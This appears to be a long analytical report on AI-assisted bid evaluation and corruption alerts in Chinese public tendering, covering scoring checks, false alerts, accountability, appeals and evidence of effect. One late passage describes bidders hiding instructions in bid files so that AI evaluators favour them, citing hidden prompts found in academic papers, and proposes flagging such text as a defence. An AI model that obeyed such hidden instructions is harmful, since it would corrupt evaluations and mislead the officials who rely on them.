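Changzhou, in Jiangsu, leaves less to the experts. Under a notice from the city's housing bureau, tenderers can choose whether to use its "intelligent" evaluation system, but those that do must accept the system's results on objective items. This applies to tenders decided mainly by price. Where technical merit also counts, the system may only prepare the bids for evaluation and carry out the preliminary review. If the system cannot check a requirement, the tenderer may accept the bidder's written promise that it complies.

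### Advice on the technical plan

AI-ABES also analyses the technical plan, including how the company would organise the work and handle the most difficult parts. It gives the experts comments for reference but does not mark the plan. The water department compares this to giving every expert the same ruler, since two people can read the same plan differently.

An AI scoring system is useful when it catches something the experts would otherwise miss. For example, a cost specialist may not notice that a plan for a river project contains no measures for the flood season, and the system can point this out. Judging whether another company's flood measures are good enough is harder and depends on the site.

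Other designs would propose the marks as well. The patent application *Intelligent auxiliary bid evaluation method and system based on AI policy reasoning* describes software that splits each bid into labelled passages and converts the scoring rules into a form a computer can apply. It then generates several possible sets of marks, links every mark to a passage from the bid so that an expert could see which passage earned the points, and discards sets that break the rules.

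But the same design lets the software count suspected collusion against a set of marks when choosing among the sets. A company could therefore lose points because its bid resembled another one, before anyone had investigated why. It would be fairer to keep the alert separate from the score, since bids from companies that colluded are invalid anyway, and similarity alone should not lower the score of a company that did not collude.

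Hainan has gone furthest in automating a whole evaluation, though for a much simpler purchase. In October 2026, the province's finance department and procurement centre used AI for the entire review in a framework agreement for multifunction printers, according to China Government Procurement News. Software can compare printer specifications directly, unlike plans for managing a river.

### The lift purchase in Hefei

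Hefei's model produced a full report on a lift purchase in 15 minutes, according to Xinhua. The same work would normally take five experts three and a half hours each. The panel examined the report and unanimously approved its conclusions.

The five experts' agreement would be good evidence that the model was right if they had gone through every bid themselves, but then the city would have saved no time. If they only read the report, the city saved several hours, but their agreement is much weaker evidence. Xinhua does not say how long they took. It reports that the NDRC declared in May 2025 that AI evaluation in Anhui had reached the level of seasoned experts, but it describes no test behind this statement.

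The model's adoption rate of 91.17% over 657 projects raises the same problem. Xinhua credits *Anhui Daily* with the details of the model's training but names no source for this rate. The wording closely matches that of the lift case, so at least some of the 657 projects were probably evaluations. If each project had five experts who decided independently, each expert would have had to accept the model's findings about 98% of the time for all five to accept them that often, since 0.98⁵ is about 0.9. The rate could reflect a model that is nearly always right or experts who seldom disagree with a machine.

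### How software checks the evaluators' marks

Trading centres already watch evaluators closely. Anhui's rules for evaluation rooms require experts to pass through a security gate, lock away their phones and stay in an area with no phone signal. Equipment monitors their speech, behaviour and movements, and they may enter and leave only once. These controls would not have stopped the bribe in Hefei, because the go-betweens had made their request before the expert began scoring. The scores are the place to look for deals made outside the room.

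Suppose five evaluators give marks out of 100 to the technical plans of two companies bidding for the county's road. Company A has bribed evaluator 5.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 78 | 84 |
| Evaluator 2 | 80 | 82 |
| Evaluator 3 | 79 | 83 |
| Evaluator 4 | 81 | 85 |
| Evaluator 5 | 95 | 70 |
| Average | 82.6 | 80.8 |
| Median | 80 | 83 |

The other four evaluators all prefer B, by an average of four points, but evaluator 5's marks give A the higher overall average. Software can detect this by comparing each mark with the panel's median, the middle mark. Evaluator 5 is 15 points above the median for A and 13 below it for B, while nobody else is more than two points away. A rule that flags gaps of ten points or more would flag only evaluator 5, who was bribed.

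A common statistical test flags values more than two standard deviations from the average, but it can never flag anyone on a panel of five. A single extreme mark also increases the standard deviation, so no mark on such a panel can be more than about 1.8 standard deviations from the average. Evaluator 5's mark for A is 1.77 standard deviations from the average, almost the maximum, and would not be flagged.

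A tender document can also limit the damage without AI by requiring that the highest and lowest marks be dropped. B would then win by 83 to 80. This works against one bribed evaluator but not against three. If evaluators 3, 4 and 5 all gave A about 95, the median would rise to 95 and the software would flag the two honest evaluators. Comparing the marks with an independent AI assessment avoids this problem because a bidder cannot bribe the model, but it works only if the model's assessment is sound.

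Bribed evaluators can also learn to stay below the threshold. If evaluator 5 had raised A's mark by nine points and lowered B's by nine, the rule would not have flagged the marks. The difference between the two averages would still have moved by 18/5 = 3.6 points, which can decide a close contest. Two evaluators doing the same could move it by 7.2 points.

To catch this, supervisors have to look across many tenders. Lü Qian says AI can find experts who give one company abnormally high marks over a long period. But experts are drawn at random, so the same expert rarely scores the same company repeatedly, and one who works with brokers may favour a different company each time. It might be better to check how often an expert's marks favour the winner. Honest experts will often prefer the winner too, so the software should compare each expert with colleagues on the same panels.

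Anhui's campaign against bid-rigging, announced in August 2026, uses the province's trading model and other systems to look for biased scoring by experts and companies that win unusually often. The province also plans to routinely anonymise bids and use evaluators in other provinces, which would make it harder for experts to recognise the bid they were bribed to favour.

Committees also include representatives whom the tenderer appoints directly rather than by random draw. Anhui's rules of November 2026 hold these representatives accountable for life for how they evaluate bids, forbid ten kinds of conduct and require them to report irregularities. Any check on marks should cover them too, because an official who has tailored the tender conditions to a company may also sit on the committee that scores that company's bid.

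### Does a smaller gap mean fairer marks?

In one of Zhejiang's pilot projects, the experts' marks differed from the AI's assessment by 5.1% on average, according to Ji. That gap was at least 75% smaller than before they had AI assistance, which implies an earlier gap of at least 20%. The system warns about large differences. Officials review the evaluation afterwards, and large gaps can affect an expert's credit record and how supervisors treat the expert.

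Ji doesn't explain how the department calculated the 5.1%. AI-ABES gives experts no mark for the technical plan, so there should be no AI mark to compare with theirs. The system may calculate a mark that it doesn't show them, or the comparison may cover other parts of the bid. Ji also doesn't explain how the department measured the gap before AI assistance, though it could have run the model on bids that experts had already scored.

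Less favouritism can hardly explain the whole improvement. Suppose one evaluator in five had been biased and the honest ones had always differed from the AI by 5.1%. The biased evaluators would then have had to differ from the AI by more than 80% to produce an average gap of 20.4%. Most of the change must therefore come from experts who were not taking bribes. They may have scored better because the system showed them the relevant passages, or they may simply have followed its comments.

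Psychologists call the second possibility automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

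Bid evaluators have at least eight years' experience, but the random draw may give them a project outside their specialism, where they are closer to beginners. They also work fast. In Xie's account of the first AI-assisted evaluation in Shijiazhuang, the system checked 18 items in each of 29 bids, producing 522 findings. It helped five experts finish this part in under an hour and a half instead of at least three hours. That gave each expert about ten seconds per finding if all five checked everything, or about 50 if they divided the bids among themselves. Ten seconds is enough to glance at a licence on the screen but not to search a thousand pages for a certificate that the system has marked as missing.

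Zhejiang's warnings give experts a further reason to agree with the machine, one the radiologists did not have. An expert who rejects bad advice may have to explain the difference to an official, while one who follows it has the same mark as the machine and probably as several colleagues. The department says the warnings are meant to make experts more careful and objective, and do not replace their judgement. That may be true for experts who have a good reason ready, but an unsure expert will be safer moving a few points closer to the machine.

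To find out how much of the 5.1% is deference, the department could record the marks experts give the plan before they see the AI's comments, and then let them revise those marks. The first marks would show how closely the experts and the model agree independently. The department could also insert wrong comments into old bids, as Dratsch and colleagues did with mammograms, and count how many experts notice. Ji reports neither test. Until someone runs them, the smaller gap is good evidence that marks have become more uniform but weak evidence that they have become fairer.

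### Who decides, and who answers for a mistake

Zhu reports that before the guidelines came out, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao described the aim as a shift from evaluation dominated by people to "AI-led review with human assistance". The guidelines are more cautious and, as Werner notes, require AI output to remain advisory. Lü Qian quotes an AI specialist, Guo Tao, who wants people to lead corruption investigations and machines to assist.

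Li's phrase describes who does the work more accurately than who has authority over the evaluation. In Shangyu, AI made 35,136 checks and people confirmed the results, so AI did lead the work. But the Tendering and Bidding Law assigns the evaluation to the committee and makes each member personally responsible for the opinions they submit. Under national measures on evaluation experts, experts also serve in an independent capacity. Neither a spokesperson's remark nor the guidelines can change these rules.

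Suppose the system misreads a scanned certificate, the committee confirms the finding, and the county excludes a qualified company. The law attributes the mistake to the committee members who signed the report. If they failed to apply the criteria in the tender document, supervisors can order a correction and, in serious cases, temporarily ban them from evaluating bids. The county is also responsible because, under the NDRC's guide, the tenderer has primary responsibility for the soundness, legality and integrity of the whole tender. The trading centre and the company that built the software have no comparable duty under the tendering law. The centre could perhaps claim against the developer under their contract, but the excluded bidder has no contract with either.

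Changzhou's arrangement fits this scheme badly. Where a tenderer must accept the system's results on objective items, the committee has little chance to correct an error, yet its members are still personally responsible for the evaluation. Under the guidelines, AI should only advise, which suggests that Changzhou should let experts overrule the system, as Shijiazhuang does.

A detailed log makes it easier to assign blame. If the system found an expired licence and an expert changed the result to a pass, supervisors can see who did it and ask why. If the log records the time spent on each page, it can also show that five experts confirmed a wrong finding within seconds. At present, supervisors have more reason to look at experts who overruled the system, because their decisions stand out.

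Experts also need a way to defend themselves. In Guizhou's rating scheme, the tenderer or its agent, trading centre staff and fellow committee members rate each expert after every tender. The supervising department verifies the ratings and handles the expert's objections. A gap between an expert's marks and an AI assessment could be one item in such a rating, but it should not automatically lower the expert's credit record, since the expert may have been the only panel member who understood the design.

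### Unusual designs and bids written for the machine

Zeng Zhen, chief engineer at Zhejiang's water design institute, told Ji that AI can find a relatively good solution but not the best one. Technical plans have no standard answer. The design of a sluice gate alone involves over 80 independent parameters, and no simple formula gives the ideal combination. An innovative plan may lie outside the historical data, so the AI may undervalue it.

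Having engineers label the training passages in pairs does not solve this. If both prefer a conventional design, they will agree, and the third engineer will never see the case. The system might then comment that the usual method is missing when a company proposes a cheaper and faster but unfamiliar way to strengthen a river bank. The officials respond that experts make the final decision and that the department will keep improving the rules and the model. The department also plans better procedures for handling objections to evaluation results.

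The first part of the answer works only if experts are willing to disagree, which the warnings discourage. Objections help only if the company learns how the system assessed its plan. To address both problems, the department could let experts mark a plan as unusual, with written reasons, and leave such cases out of their deviation scores. A bribed expert might misuse this exception, but investigators could check the written reasons.

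Zeng knows this difficulty first-hand because his institute also designs water projects. Ji adds that bidders may study which bids the AI scores highly and use AI to write similar ones. The tool advertised on China.com is already sold for tailoring bids to human evaluators. The advertisement promises that it will extract the scoring criteria from a tender document in seconds and build the bid around them. In the advertisement's example, a company goes from 100 bids a year with a 3% success rate to 300 bids with 8%, and so from three contracts to 24. Not every company can improve its success rate this way, because if 30 companies compete for one contract, their average chance is one in 30, whatever they use to write their bids.

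Companies can legitimately write their bids to the criteria, and this can help if it stops them forgetting flood-season measures. But a bid can contain every phrase the system checks for even when the company has no intention or ability to do what it describes. A model that checks whether each point is present and well written may miss an empty plan that a person might recognise. The experts can test for this by checking whether the plan names the actual site, the machines and the people who would do the work, and whether the price would cover them.

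Some bidders may hide instructions to the AI in their bid files. In 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found academic papers that contained instructions for AI reviewers to praise them, in white text or tiny type that a human reader would not notice. Evaluation software should therefore give the AI only the text a person can see on the page, and flag any hidden text.

For this problem, too, Zhejiang's officials promise to keep updating the model and rules while using them. Frequent changes make it harder to predict how the system will assess a plan, but they can also lead it to give the same plan different comments in April and September. The department therefore needs to fix one version before each tender opens and keep a copy in case a losing bidder objects.

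## From an alert to a corruption case

The best-known Chinese case of an alert leading to a conviction involved a project to light up the centre of Jiangshan, a small city in Zhejiang. Some years ago, 26 companies bid for the first phase. The city's discipline inspectors later ran the records through a supervision system. Lü Qian reports that the winner's credentials and technical capacity were unremarkable, but its marks for them were well above average. The system issued two alerts, one for unfair evaluators and one for bid-rigging.

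The scores led the inspectors to Feng Jiang, who headed the financing and construction department of the city's state-owned asset management centre. According to Phoenix, he had also worked for years in the department that prepared projects at the city's investment company. Reuters reports that he was detained in January 2025. That November, a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison for taking bribes.

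### What the system found and what people found

| Finding | Source |
|---|---|
| The winner's marks were far above average, though its qualifications were ordinary | The system |
| The evaluators may have been unfair and the tender rigged | The system, as two alerts |
| The head of the winning company had asked for help through Feng | Investigators |
| The company head paid 500,000 yuan | Investigators |
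| Feng tailored the specification of another project in 2020 and took over 200,000 yuan | Investigators, who used the system to recheck his other projects |

Accounts of the 500,000 yuan differ. In Lü Qian's account, the company head used Feng to approach the person in charge of the tender. Phoenix adds that someone interfered with the evaluators, and Reuters describes Feng as a middleman who paid off members of evaluation committees. The commentator Ma Jiangbo writes in *用AI查贪官* (2026) that the money was split equally.

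These versions are consistent if Feng and the person in charge shared the money and one of them then pressured the evaluators. An equal split would have given Feng 250,000 yuan. With the bribe from 2020, he would have taken more than 450,000 yuan, which matches the "hundreds of thousands" in the Reuters report. Only Reuters mentions payments to evaluators, so that part is the least certain. A 2016 interpretation by China's top court and prosecutors sets a normal minimum of three years in prison for bribes of 200,000 yuan or more. The court in Feng's case therefore probably found mitigating circumstances, such as a full confession.

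The accounts also disagree about how much the system did. Reuters reports that AI flagged several projects before Feng's detention, whereas Lü Qian and Phoenix describe one flagged project and a second round of checks after the breakthrough. Ma treats the tailored specification as part of the lighting tender, but Phoenix places it in the 2020 project. A blog post by jeffxiong, *The Sword That Cuts Inward*, also credits the system with connecting shareholders and social contacts, but Lü Qian says investigators uncovered the relationships.

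The system's bid-rigging alert was correct only in a broad sense. Chinese law counts a secret deal between a bidder and the tenderer's side as bid-rigging, and the investigators found something of that kind. None of these accounts describes the other 25 companies as cover bidders. An investigator who took the alert to mean collusion among the companies could have spent months investigating the wrong people.

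The analysis may have been fairly simple. Ma says such systems still mostly compare data with human-written rules, and that Zhejiang turned the methods in more than 1,000 past cases into about 300 rules. An experienced inspector would also notice an ordinary company with exceptional marks, but only after opening the right file. Wang Rongfei, who works for Jiangshan's discipline inspectors, told state broadcaster CCTV that there are too many tenders to look at each one.

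### Who receives an alert

If a trading centre's software finds two suspiciously similar bids for the county's road, the centre passes the alert to the department that supervises road tenders, which can open an administrative case. In Pengze County, two bids carried the same machine code, and the water bureau investigated and confirmed the collusion before fining the companies, according to Jiujiang's planning commission.

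If the facts suggest a crime, the department refers the case to the police, who can open a criminal case if, for example, the rigged contract is worth at least 4 million yuan. Suspicions about an official go to the discipline inspectors. Under the Supervision Law's implementing regulations, the inspectors share offices and staff with the state supervision commission, so the same body can discipline a Party member and investigate the bribe. Prosecutors then decide whether to bring charges.

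A case in Wugang, Hunan, followed most of this route. The owner of a road project had divided the work on its two side lanes into contracts of about 3.25 million and 2.77 million yuan. Each was below the 4 million yuan threshold for compulsory open tendering, but together they came to 6.02 million. Phoenix reports that a model designed to detect split projects flagged them. Officials then found that the two contracts shared the same owner, location, type of work and source of funds, and had started at nearly the same time. They passed the lead to discipline inspectors, who opened cases against three people at the state-owned company responsible, including its chairman and general manager.

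Sometimes the discipline inspectors run the models themselves. In July 2026 the inspectors stationed at China's customs administration added a tendering module to their supervision platform. It has 65 screening models covering 25 points before, during and after a tender, and it holds data on more than 40,000 customs projects. China Newsweek's *整治招投标领域腐败，中央纪委出手了* (2026) reports that people recheck the models' results before the inspectors pursue them.

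Headquarters sent local inspectors a risk notice after one project at the Nanning customs office had an abnormal winning price. The inspectors visited 12 companies, drew a map of the connections among 44 frequent winners, and found bid-rigging and improper payments. Most of the evidence came from the visits and the map.

### What "a reference" means

The guidelines call for using AI to look for clues and, in Reuters's translation, "provide a reference for relevant authorities enforcing discipline and laws". "Discipline" here means the Party's rules. A reference is information that the recipient may use or set aside. It does not oblige the police to open a case, and they cannot adopt it as a finding.

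Under the implementing regulations, supervision commission officials must decide important matters collectively, including how to handle leads and whether to open a case. An investigator with an alert therefore has to persuade colleagues that it justifies opening a case.

At its plenary session in January 2026, the CCDI, the Party's discipline inspection body, called for big-data supervision and AI in tendering, China Newsweek reports. The session's communique also emphasised lawful and regulated use of technology, according to *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026). Ma notes that in June the CCDI said it would develop a large language model for discipline inspection "steadily and prudently". He thinks officials avoid the popular phrase "AI anti-corruption" because it suggests that the machine decides who is guilty.

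Alerts can also stall when they have to pass from one office to another. In *数智赋能纪检监察监督的现实困境与优化路径* (2026), Wang Lehang and Li Hongquan argue that digital rules can conflict with how organisations actually work, which raises the barriers between them. A transport bureau, for example, may classify companies differently from the police or be reluctant to share its files.

### Reopening old projects

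The same software can check tenders that ended years ago. At least four provinces and province-level cities (Anhui, Shanghai, Sichuan and Jiangxi) were using AI to re-examine old projects in 2026, according to Phoenix.

Shanghai's supervision platform for construction tenders began trial operation on 28 May. Lü Qian reports that by the end of November it had rechecked the data of 12,000 past projects, or about 65 a day, but does not report how many looked suspicious. The procurement scholar Wang Conghu told Phoenix that just finding the papers for one project by hand takes three to five days, and sometimes more than a week. At three days each, finding the papers for 12,000 projects would take one person 36,000 working days, or roughly 144 years.

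Ma's *招投标倒查13年，问责大潮来了* (2026) reports that Anhui's review of all construction projects since 2021 covers buildings, roads, waterways, water projects and farmland improvement. Officials are to look for tailored bidding conditions, secret deals during bidding, and winners who later passed the work to others.

Jiangxi is going back further, to November 2012, and including government procurement and purchases by state-owned companies. Ma argues that this is feasible because electronic tendering began to spread in 2012 and the systems kept each file's network address, upload time and machine code. Ma is probably too optimistic about the early years. Wang says many places sped up the move to online tendering during the pandemic, so many older bids may exist only on paper. A model can compare scanned pages, but a scan does not show which computer produced the original.

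Time limits also restrict what officials can do with old cases. Officials generally cannot impose a fine if nobody discovers the offence within two years. The time limit for prosecuting bid-rigging, which carries at most three years in prison, is normally five years. The International Bar Association's *Enhanced enforcement against bid rigging in China* argues that reviewing old projects in effect overcomes such barriers.

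That applies more to officials than to companies. Party discipline has no time limit, and a bribe of 200,000 yuan or more can normally be prosecuted within 15 years. A company that rigged a tender in 2013 and then stopped is probably safe from a fine, but the official it bribed may still be punished. Old alerts should therefore matter most in cases like Feng's, where a rigged tender leads to a bribe.

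### How many alerts are false

Investigators cannot pursue every alert, so the share that are correct matters. In a hypothetical example, suppose 500 of 10,000 tenders are rigged, and a tool catches 80% of the rigged ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigged | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Honest | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

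Only 400 of the 875 alerts, or 46%, are correct. The tool rarely flags an honest tender, but there are 19 honest tenders for every rigged one, so the false alerts add up. The tool is still useful because nearly half of the tenders it flags are rigged, compared with one in 20 of those an inspector would pick at random.

The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how common rigging is. If only 100 of the 10,000 tenders were rigged, the same tool would give 80 true alerts and 495 false ones, so about six in seven would be wrong. An agency that based its expectations on a district where rigging is common could badly overestimate how many alerts are correct in a district where it is rare.

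A second test can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose investigators apply it to the original 875 alerts, and it has the same error rates as the first test but its mistakes are unrelated. Both tests would flag about 320 rigged tenders and 24 honest ones, so 93% of the remaining alerts would be right. But investigators would miss 180 rigged tenders, compared with 100 with the first test alone. Real tests are seldom independent, since an unusual project can have both unusual prices and unusual scores.

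Hubei's system began a province-wide trial in November 2025 and connects 13 trading systems with data from five provincial departments. China Newsweek reports that it screened 66,935 projects and produced 121,913 alerts, nearly two per project, and that officials were still checking them. If 5% of the projects were rigged and each of those set off ten alerts, the rigged projects would account for only about 33,000 alerts. The other 88,000 or so would concern honest tenders, although many may be about minor irregularities and not collusion.

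Zhejiang reports a much higher rate. By August 2025 its supervision system had issued 198,000 "red" alerts, and officials had verified 73% of them, according to Ma. These alerts came from 40 fields of government and were presumably the most serious kind. Some are easy to check. In Ningbo, one showed that a village official had claimed unemployment benefit while receiving a government subsidy for his post, and two sets of records were enough to confirm it.

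"Verified" may mean only that the flagged facts were true. Zhejiang's 73% comes to about 145,000 alerts, but only 59,000 became leads about possible wrongdoing. Several alerts can concern the same lead, so the true share of useful alerts is somewhere below 73%. In Wuhan, a model that monitors housing repair funds produced 260 alerts from August 2026, and 65 of them, a quarter, had become leads by the start of November.

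### What investigators still have to prove

The AI specialist Guo Tao told Lü Qian that AI output is a lead, not legal evidence. Wang says the same of an unusually high mark, because software can detect it but cannot establish whether the evaluator took a bribe, misread the criteria or recognised an unusually good plan.

The records behind an alert can be evidence even though a risk score of 87 proves nothing. Two bid files with the same machine code, for example, can be evidence if investigators preserve the originals and show where they came from. The tendering law's implementing regulations treat abnormally similar bids as collusion, so a department can fine two companies without finding a written agreement. It still has to examine the bids itself and consider any innocent explanation.

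A criminal case needs more than an alert, because prosecutors have to show that people deliberately arranged the outcome and what each of them did. A Pengze County case in *涉规避招标、评标专家误评等，九江公布一批典型案例* (2026) shows the kind of evidence that helps. A man surnamed Ouyang rented the licences of two companies to bid for a road extension. Before the bids were opened, he sent each company its bid price over WeChat. One of them won, and he sold the job to someone else. Software might have detected a pattern in the prices, but the messages showed who had set them. The housing bureau treated this as an administrative case and fined those involved 295,000 yuan, and Ouyang gave up 2.2 million yuan in illegal gains.

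To prove bribery, investigators must also connect the money with the official's position. In Feng's case, they had to show that he took the payments and used his position or influence for the companies in return. The high-scoring company would have looked just as suspicious if an incompetent panel had chosen it without being bribed.

Guo warns that anyone who treats an algorithm's alert as fact will start the case with a fixed idea. An alert headed "bid-rigging" makes an ordinary phone call between two bidders look sinister, and the investigator may then interview only people likely to confirm the suspicion. Ma warns of a related management problem, in which unassessed alerts become quotas for local offices to fill.

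A supervisor could reduce the first risk by giving some case files to a second investigator without the alert attached. The supervisor could also mix in files that the system had not flagged, to see whether investigators can still tell a weak case from a strong one.

An alert has to include its reasons for any of these checks to work. Wang says a system that flags a company must specify whether the problem is an abnormal price, a shared employee or a common shareholder. Guo wants it to record which data it used and how it reached the result. The alert in Jiangshan was easy to explain, since anyone could compare the winner's marks with its qualifications. If a neural network gives a company an 83% probability of abnormal behaviour, that result is much harder to check, and the company could hardly respond to it.

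### How to contest a result

A bidder that loses a contract because of an AI tool can use the ordinary complaint procedure. The tenderer must publish the recommended winners for at least three days, and it has three days to answer an objection. A dissatisfied company can complain to the supervising department within ten days of learning of the problem. Once the department accepts the complaint, it normally has 30 working days to decide.

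Complaints can succeed. In July 2026 bidders challenged the result of a tender for a school building in Lushan, Jiangxi. Investigators found that the evaluation committee had rejected bids without sufficient grounds, and the school had to run the tender again. In September the housing bureau barred all five evaluators from compulsory tenders for six months. The notice does not mention AI, but a company rejected because AI misread a certificate could complain in the same way.

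Before the department fines a company or bans an expert, it must disclose the facts and grounds and hear the other side. The company or expert can then ask for administrative reconsideration or sue. An official punished by the supervision commission has a month to ask it to review the decision, and can then appeal to the commission above it. In a criminal trial, the official can also challenge the evidence.

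These remedies come late for someone wrongly suspected because of an alert. A company may never learn that software flagged it, so it cannot correct the error. An official in the supervision commission's custody has no access to a lawyer until the case reaches the prosecutors. An innocent person could therefore spend months in detention because of a false alert, so the checks made before detention matter more than the appeal.

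Companies can also suffer before anyone has established wrongdoing. In September 2025, Jiangxi's housing department named 11,492 construction companies and gave them ten working days to contact officials and help verify their bidding records. According to Ma, the department threatened to freeze the trading-platform accounts of companies that did not. Construction companies need these accounts to bid for most public work. Ma does not explain how the department chose the companies it named.

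### Personal data

The systems need information about people as well as companies to find hidden relationships. Wang says investigators can combine shareholdings with employees' social insurance and tax records. This can expose supposedly independent companies that share staff. Finding a bribe paid through a relative requires data on officials' families, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

China's personal information law lets public bodies process such data for their legal duties, but only as far as those duties require. Using a model to search every official's relatives for an unknown offence stretches that limit further than using it to check the people involved in a suspicious tender. Guo recommends strict access rights, masking of personal details and a complete log of who looked at what. The data could also be stolen. The bid riggers in Shaoxing bought evaluators' names that a hacker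 had taken from an official database, and a platform that also held data on the evaluators' relatives, employers and taxes would be worth far more to such a group.

### Deterrence and caution

Keeping old tenders open to inspection could frighten officials who rely on the passage of time to protect them. Someone who plans to collect a bribe after retirement now has to expect software to recheck the contract every few years. *数字技术嵌入“三不腐”机制的路径探析* (2026), a paper on digital tools and corruption, argues that algorithmic warnings strengthen deterrence but cautions against expecting technology to solve the problem alone.

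Feng's own statements give this only weak support. According to jeffxiong, he testified that he had been "quite worried" because his actions would leave data showing risks or contradictions. According to Lü Qian's report, he had thought nobody would discover what two people did in secret. He may have felt both at different times, but he took the money. Other measures also make it hard to isolate the effect of AI. Hunan pays informants up to 100,000 yuan for a confirmed tip about bid-rigging, and since January 2026 managers of centrally owned companies have remained liable for major decisions after they retire.

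Honest officials may become cautious as well. Wang has found that some tenderers now hesitate to hold normal meetings with companies, though he bases this on his fieldwork and gives no figures, so it is unclear how common the reluctance is. The NDRC's guide to tenderers' responsibilities requires staff to follow local rules on recording and reporting anyone who asks about a tender or tries to interfere in it. Staff who fail to report can be held to account, so it is understandable that some would rather avoid meetings they might have to report.

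Some caution is justified, because corrupt deals often begin at this stage. A business owner who had taken part in tenders told China Newsweek that tenderers talk to likely bidders before the formal process starts and that some officials use these talks to make deals. But the guide expects tenderers to research the market. A county that hasn't talked to any builders may ask for an outdated method or set a price ceiling too low for any competent company.

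The companies harmed least will be those that already know the officials, because they understand what the county wants without a meeting. A newcomer with a cheaper way to build the road may never get to explain it. The county could instead invite every interested company to a public session and publish the questions and answers. Officials would then have a record to show if a system later flagged the winner.

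## Whether such systems reduce corruption

An AI system that deters some officials and helps investigators catch others could make the number of corruption cases rise or fall. Suppose a province has 100 rigged tenders a year and investigators catch 5% of them. It then installs a system, and the number of cases rises from 5 to 12. Any of the last three rows could explain the rise:

| | Rigged tenders | Share caught | Cases |
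|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| After, if rigging fell | 60 | 20% | 12 |
| After, if rigging stayed the same | 100 | 12% | 12 |
| After, if rigging grew | 150 | 8% | 12 |

### What the Chinese figures measure

A system can lead to more alerts, more cases, fewer rigged tenders, or lower prices and better work. Nearly all the Chinese figures are for alerts and cases, and they come from the bodies that run the systems or from local officials.

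| Outcome | Chinese figures | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| More alerts | Many, such as Hubei's 121,913 | An outside check of how many were right |
| More cases | Some, such as Hefei's 324 | Cases in similar cities without the system |
| Fewer rigged tenders | Only indirect signs, such as complaints | Expert audits of random tenders, with and without the system |
| Lower prices or better work | None for the AI tools | Prices, delays and defects in similar places, before and after |

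Lü Jingsheng argued for using AI in an October 2026 essay for the Kunlunce Research Institute, a nationalist think tank. His local examples, translated into English in *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption* (Cowhig, 2026), are also counts of alerts and cases. In Xuyong County, Sichuan, investigators searched nearly ten years of data, identified 35 abnormal winning bids and opened cases against seven people. In Jingmen, Hubei, 43 models flagged over 3,900 suspicious entries, which yielded 85 leads, about one per 46 entries.

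Shangyu, a district of Shaoxing in Zhejiang, cites its low number of complaints as evidence of success. Wu Keqin and Dong Ying (2026) report in *Zhejiang Daily* that the government there invests over 10 billion yuan a year in construction but receives fewer than ten complaints a year about misconduct in those projects. Researchers from the provincial Party school visited between March 2024 and June 2025 and now teach Shangyu as a model. The low number could mean that there is little corruption, or that people see no point in complaining. Shangyu also tightened its supervision of intermediary firms and standardised its procedures, so software might have contributed little even if corruption did fall.

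The usual way to isolate a system's effect, which economists call difference-in-differences, is to compare changes in places that adopt it early with changes in places that adopt it later. If winning bids fell from 95% to 90% of the price ceiling in the early counties and from 95% to 93% in the others, the estimated effect would be a drop of three percentage points. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

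China's gradual rollouts are well suited to such studies. Yu Xiaoyue and colleagues (2026) used differences in when cities set up trading centres, but measured how far companies adopted digital technology rather than how corrupt the tenders were. Zhejiang's water department could have done a similar study during the months when only some places had its evaluation system.

### Chinese studies of related reforms

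The closest Chinese estimate for trading centres is second-hand. Wang Conghu told Phoenix that one of his students had studied reforms in the Yangtze delta that put public trading under unified supervision. According to Wang, the reforms reduced the number of people committing crimes in public office by about four a year for every 10,000 public employees, with larger effects where corruption had been worse. He did not describe the method. Recorded crimes can also fall because investigators find fewer, so the result should be checked against a second measure, such as prices.

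*Anticorruption Enforcement and Sale Mechanism Choice in China's Land Market* (Manso, 2026) examined prices. Chinese local governments sell land-use rights either at an ordinary auction or through a "listing", a two-stage sale that gives officials more chances to keep bidders out. An earlier study of 15 cities found that officials steered sought-after plots towards listings, which often attracted only one bidder.

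Manso combined land sales with records of corruption indictments in each prefecture and weighted the data to account for other differences between prefectures and months. Prefectures were 7.8 percentage points less likely to hold any listings over the five months around an indictment. Indictments also raised the mean price per square metre by 6.8%, which benefits the public because the government is the seller. Manso thinks the indictments deterred corrupt sales and also made officials avoid listings in borderline cases.

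This supports part of the argument for AI in tendering, since officials seem to respond when they see others caught. But the deterrent was an indictment, and an alert that leads to no prosecution may not deter anyone.

Chen Qianmiao's study of more than 300,000 procurement projects in one province from 2006 to 2021 found that corruption investigations temporarily increased competition and reduced signs of manipulation, which suggests that their deterrent effect fades. The pattern came mainly from investigations of high-ranking officials. A system that checks every tender might do better because it would keep running after inspectors leave, although nobody has tested this.

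Chen also estimated what would happen if anonymous experts reviewed tender documents before publication and the buyer removed every unnecessary requirement. Winning prices would fall by 18% and quality would rise by 3%. About 70% of the benefit would come from more competitive bidding and the rest from companies that would not otherwise have bid.

These figures come from an economic model, not a trial, but they are the best available indication of what checking tender documents could achieve. An AI checker would achieve less if it missed tailored conditions or if tenderers ignored its alerts. Chen tested whether her statistical method could identify rigged tenders by having five experts read the documents for 500 projects without knowing who had bid. Their judgments matched the method's results for 81% of the projects.

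### Evidence from abroad

The strongest foreign study of construction tenders, *The impact of electronic procurement of public works contracts*, examines electronic procurement without AI. It uses the fact that Indian states and Indonesian provinces moved tendering online at different times. The change had no detectable effect on the prices governments paid, but it improved road quality in India, where the researchers had an independent measure, and reduced delays in Indonesia. The bidding data suggest that online tendering brought in better companies, often from other regions.

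An evaluation based only on prices would have missed this benefit, so a study in China should also include road inspections. China may not see the same effect, because much of its tendering is already online. AI adds checks of the documents and bids that the platforms already hold.

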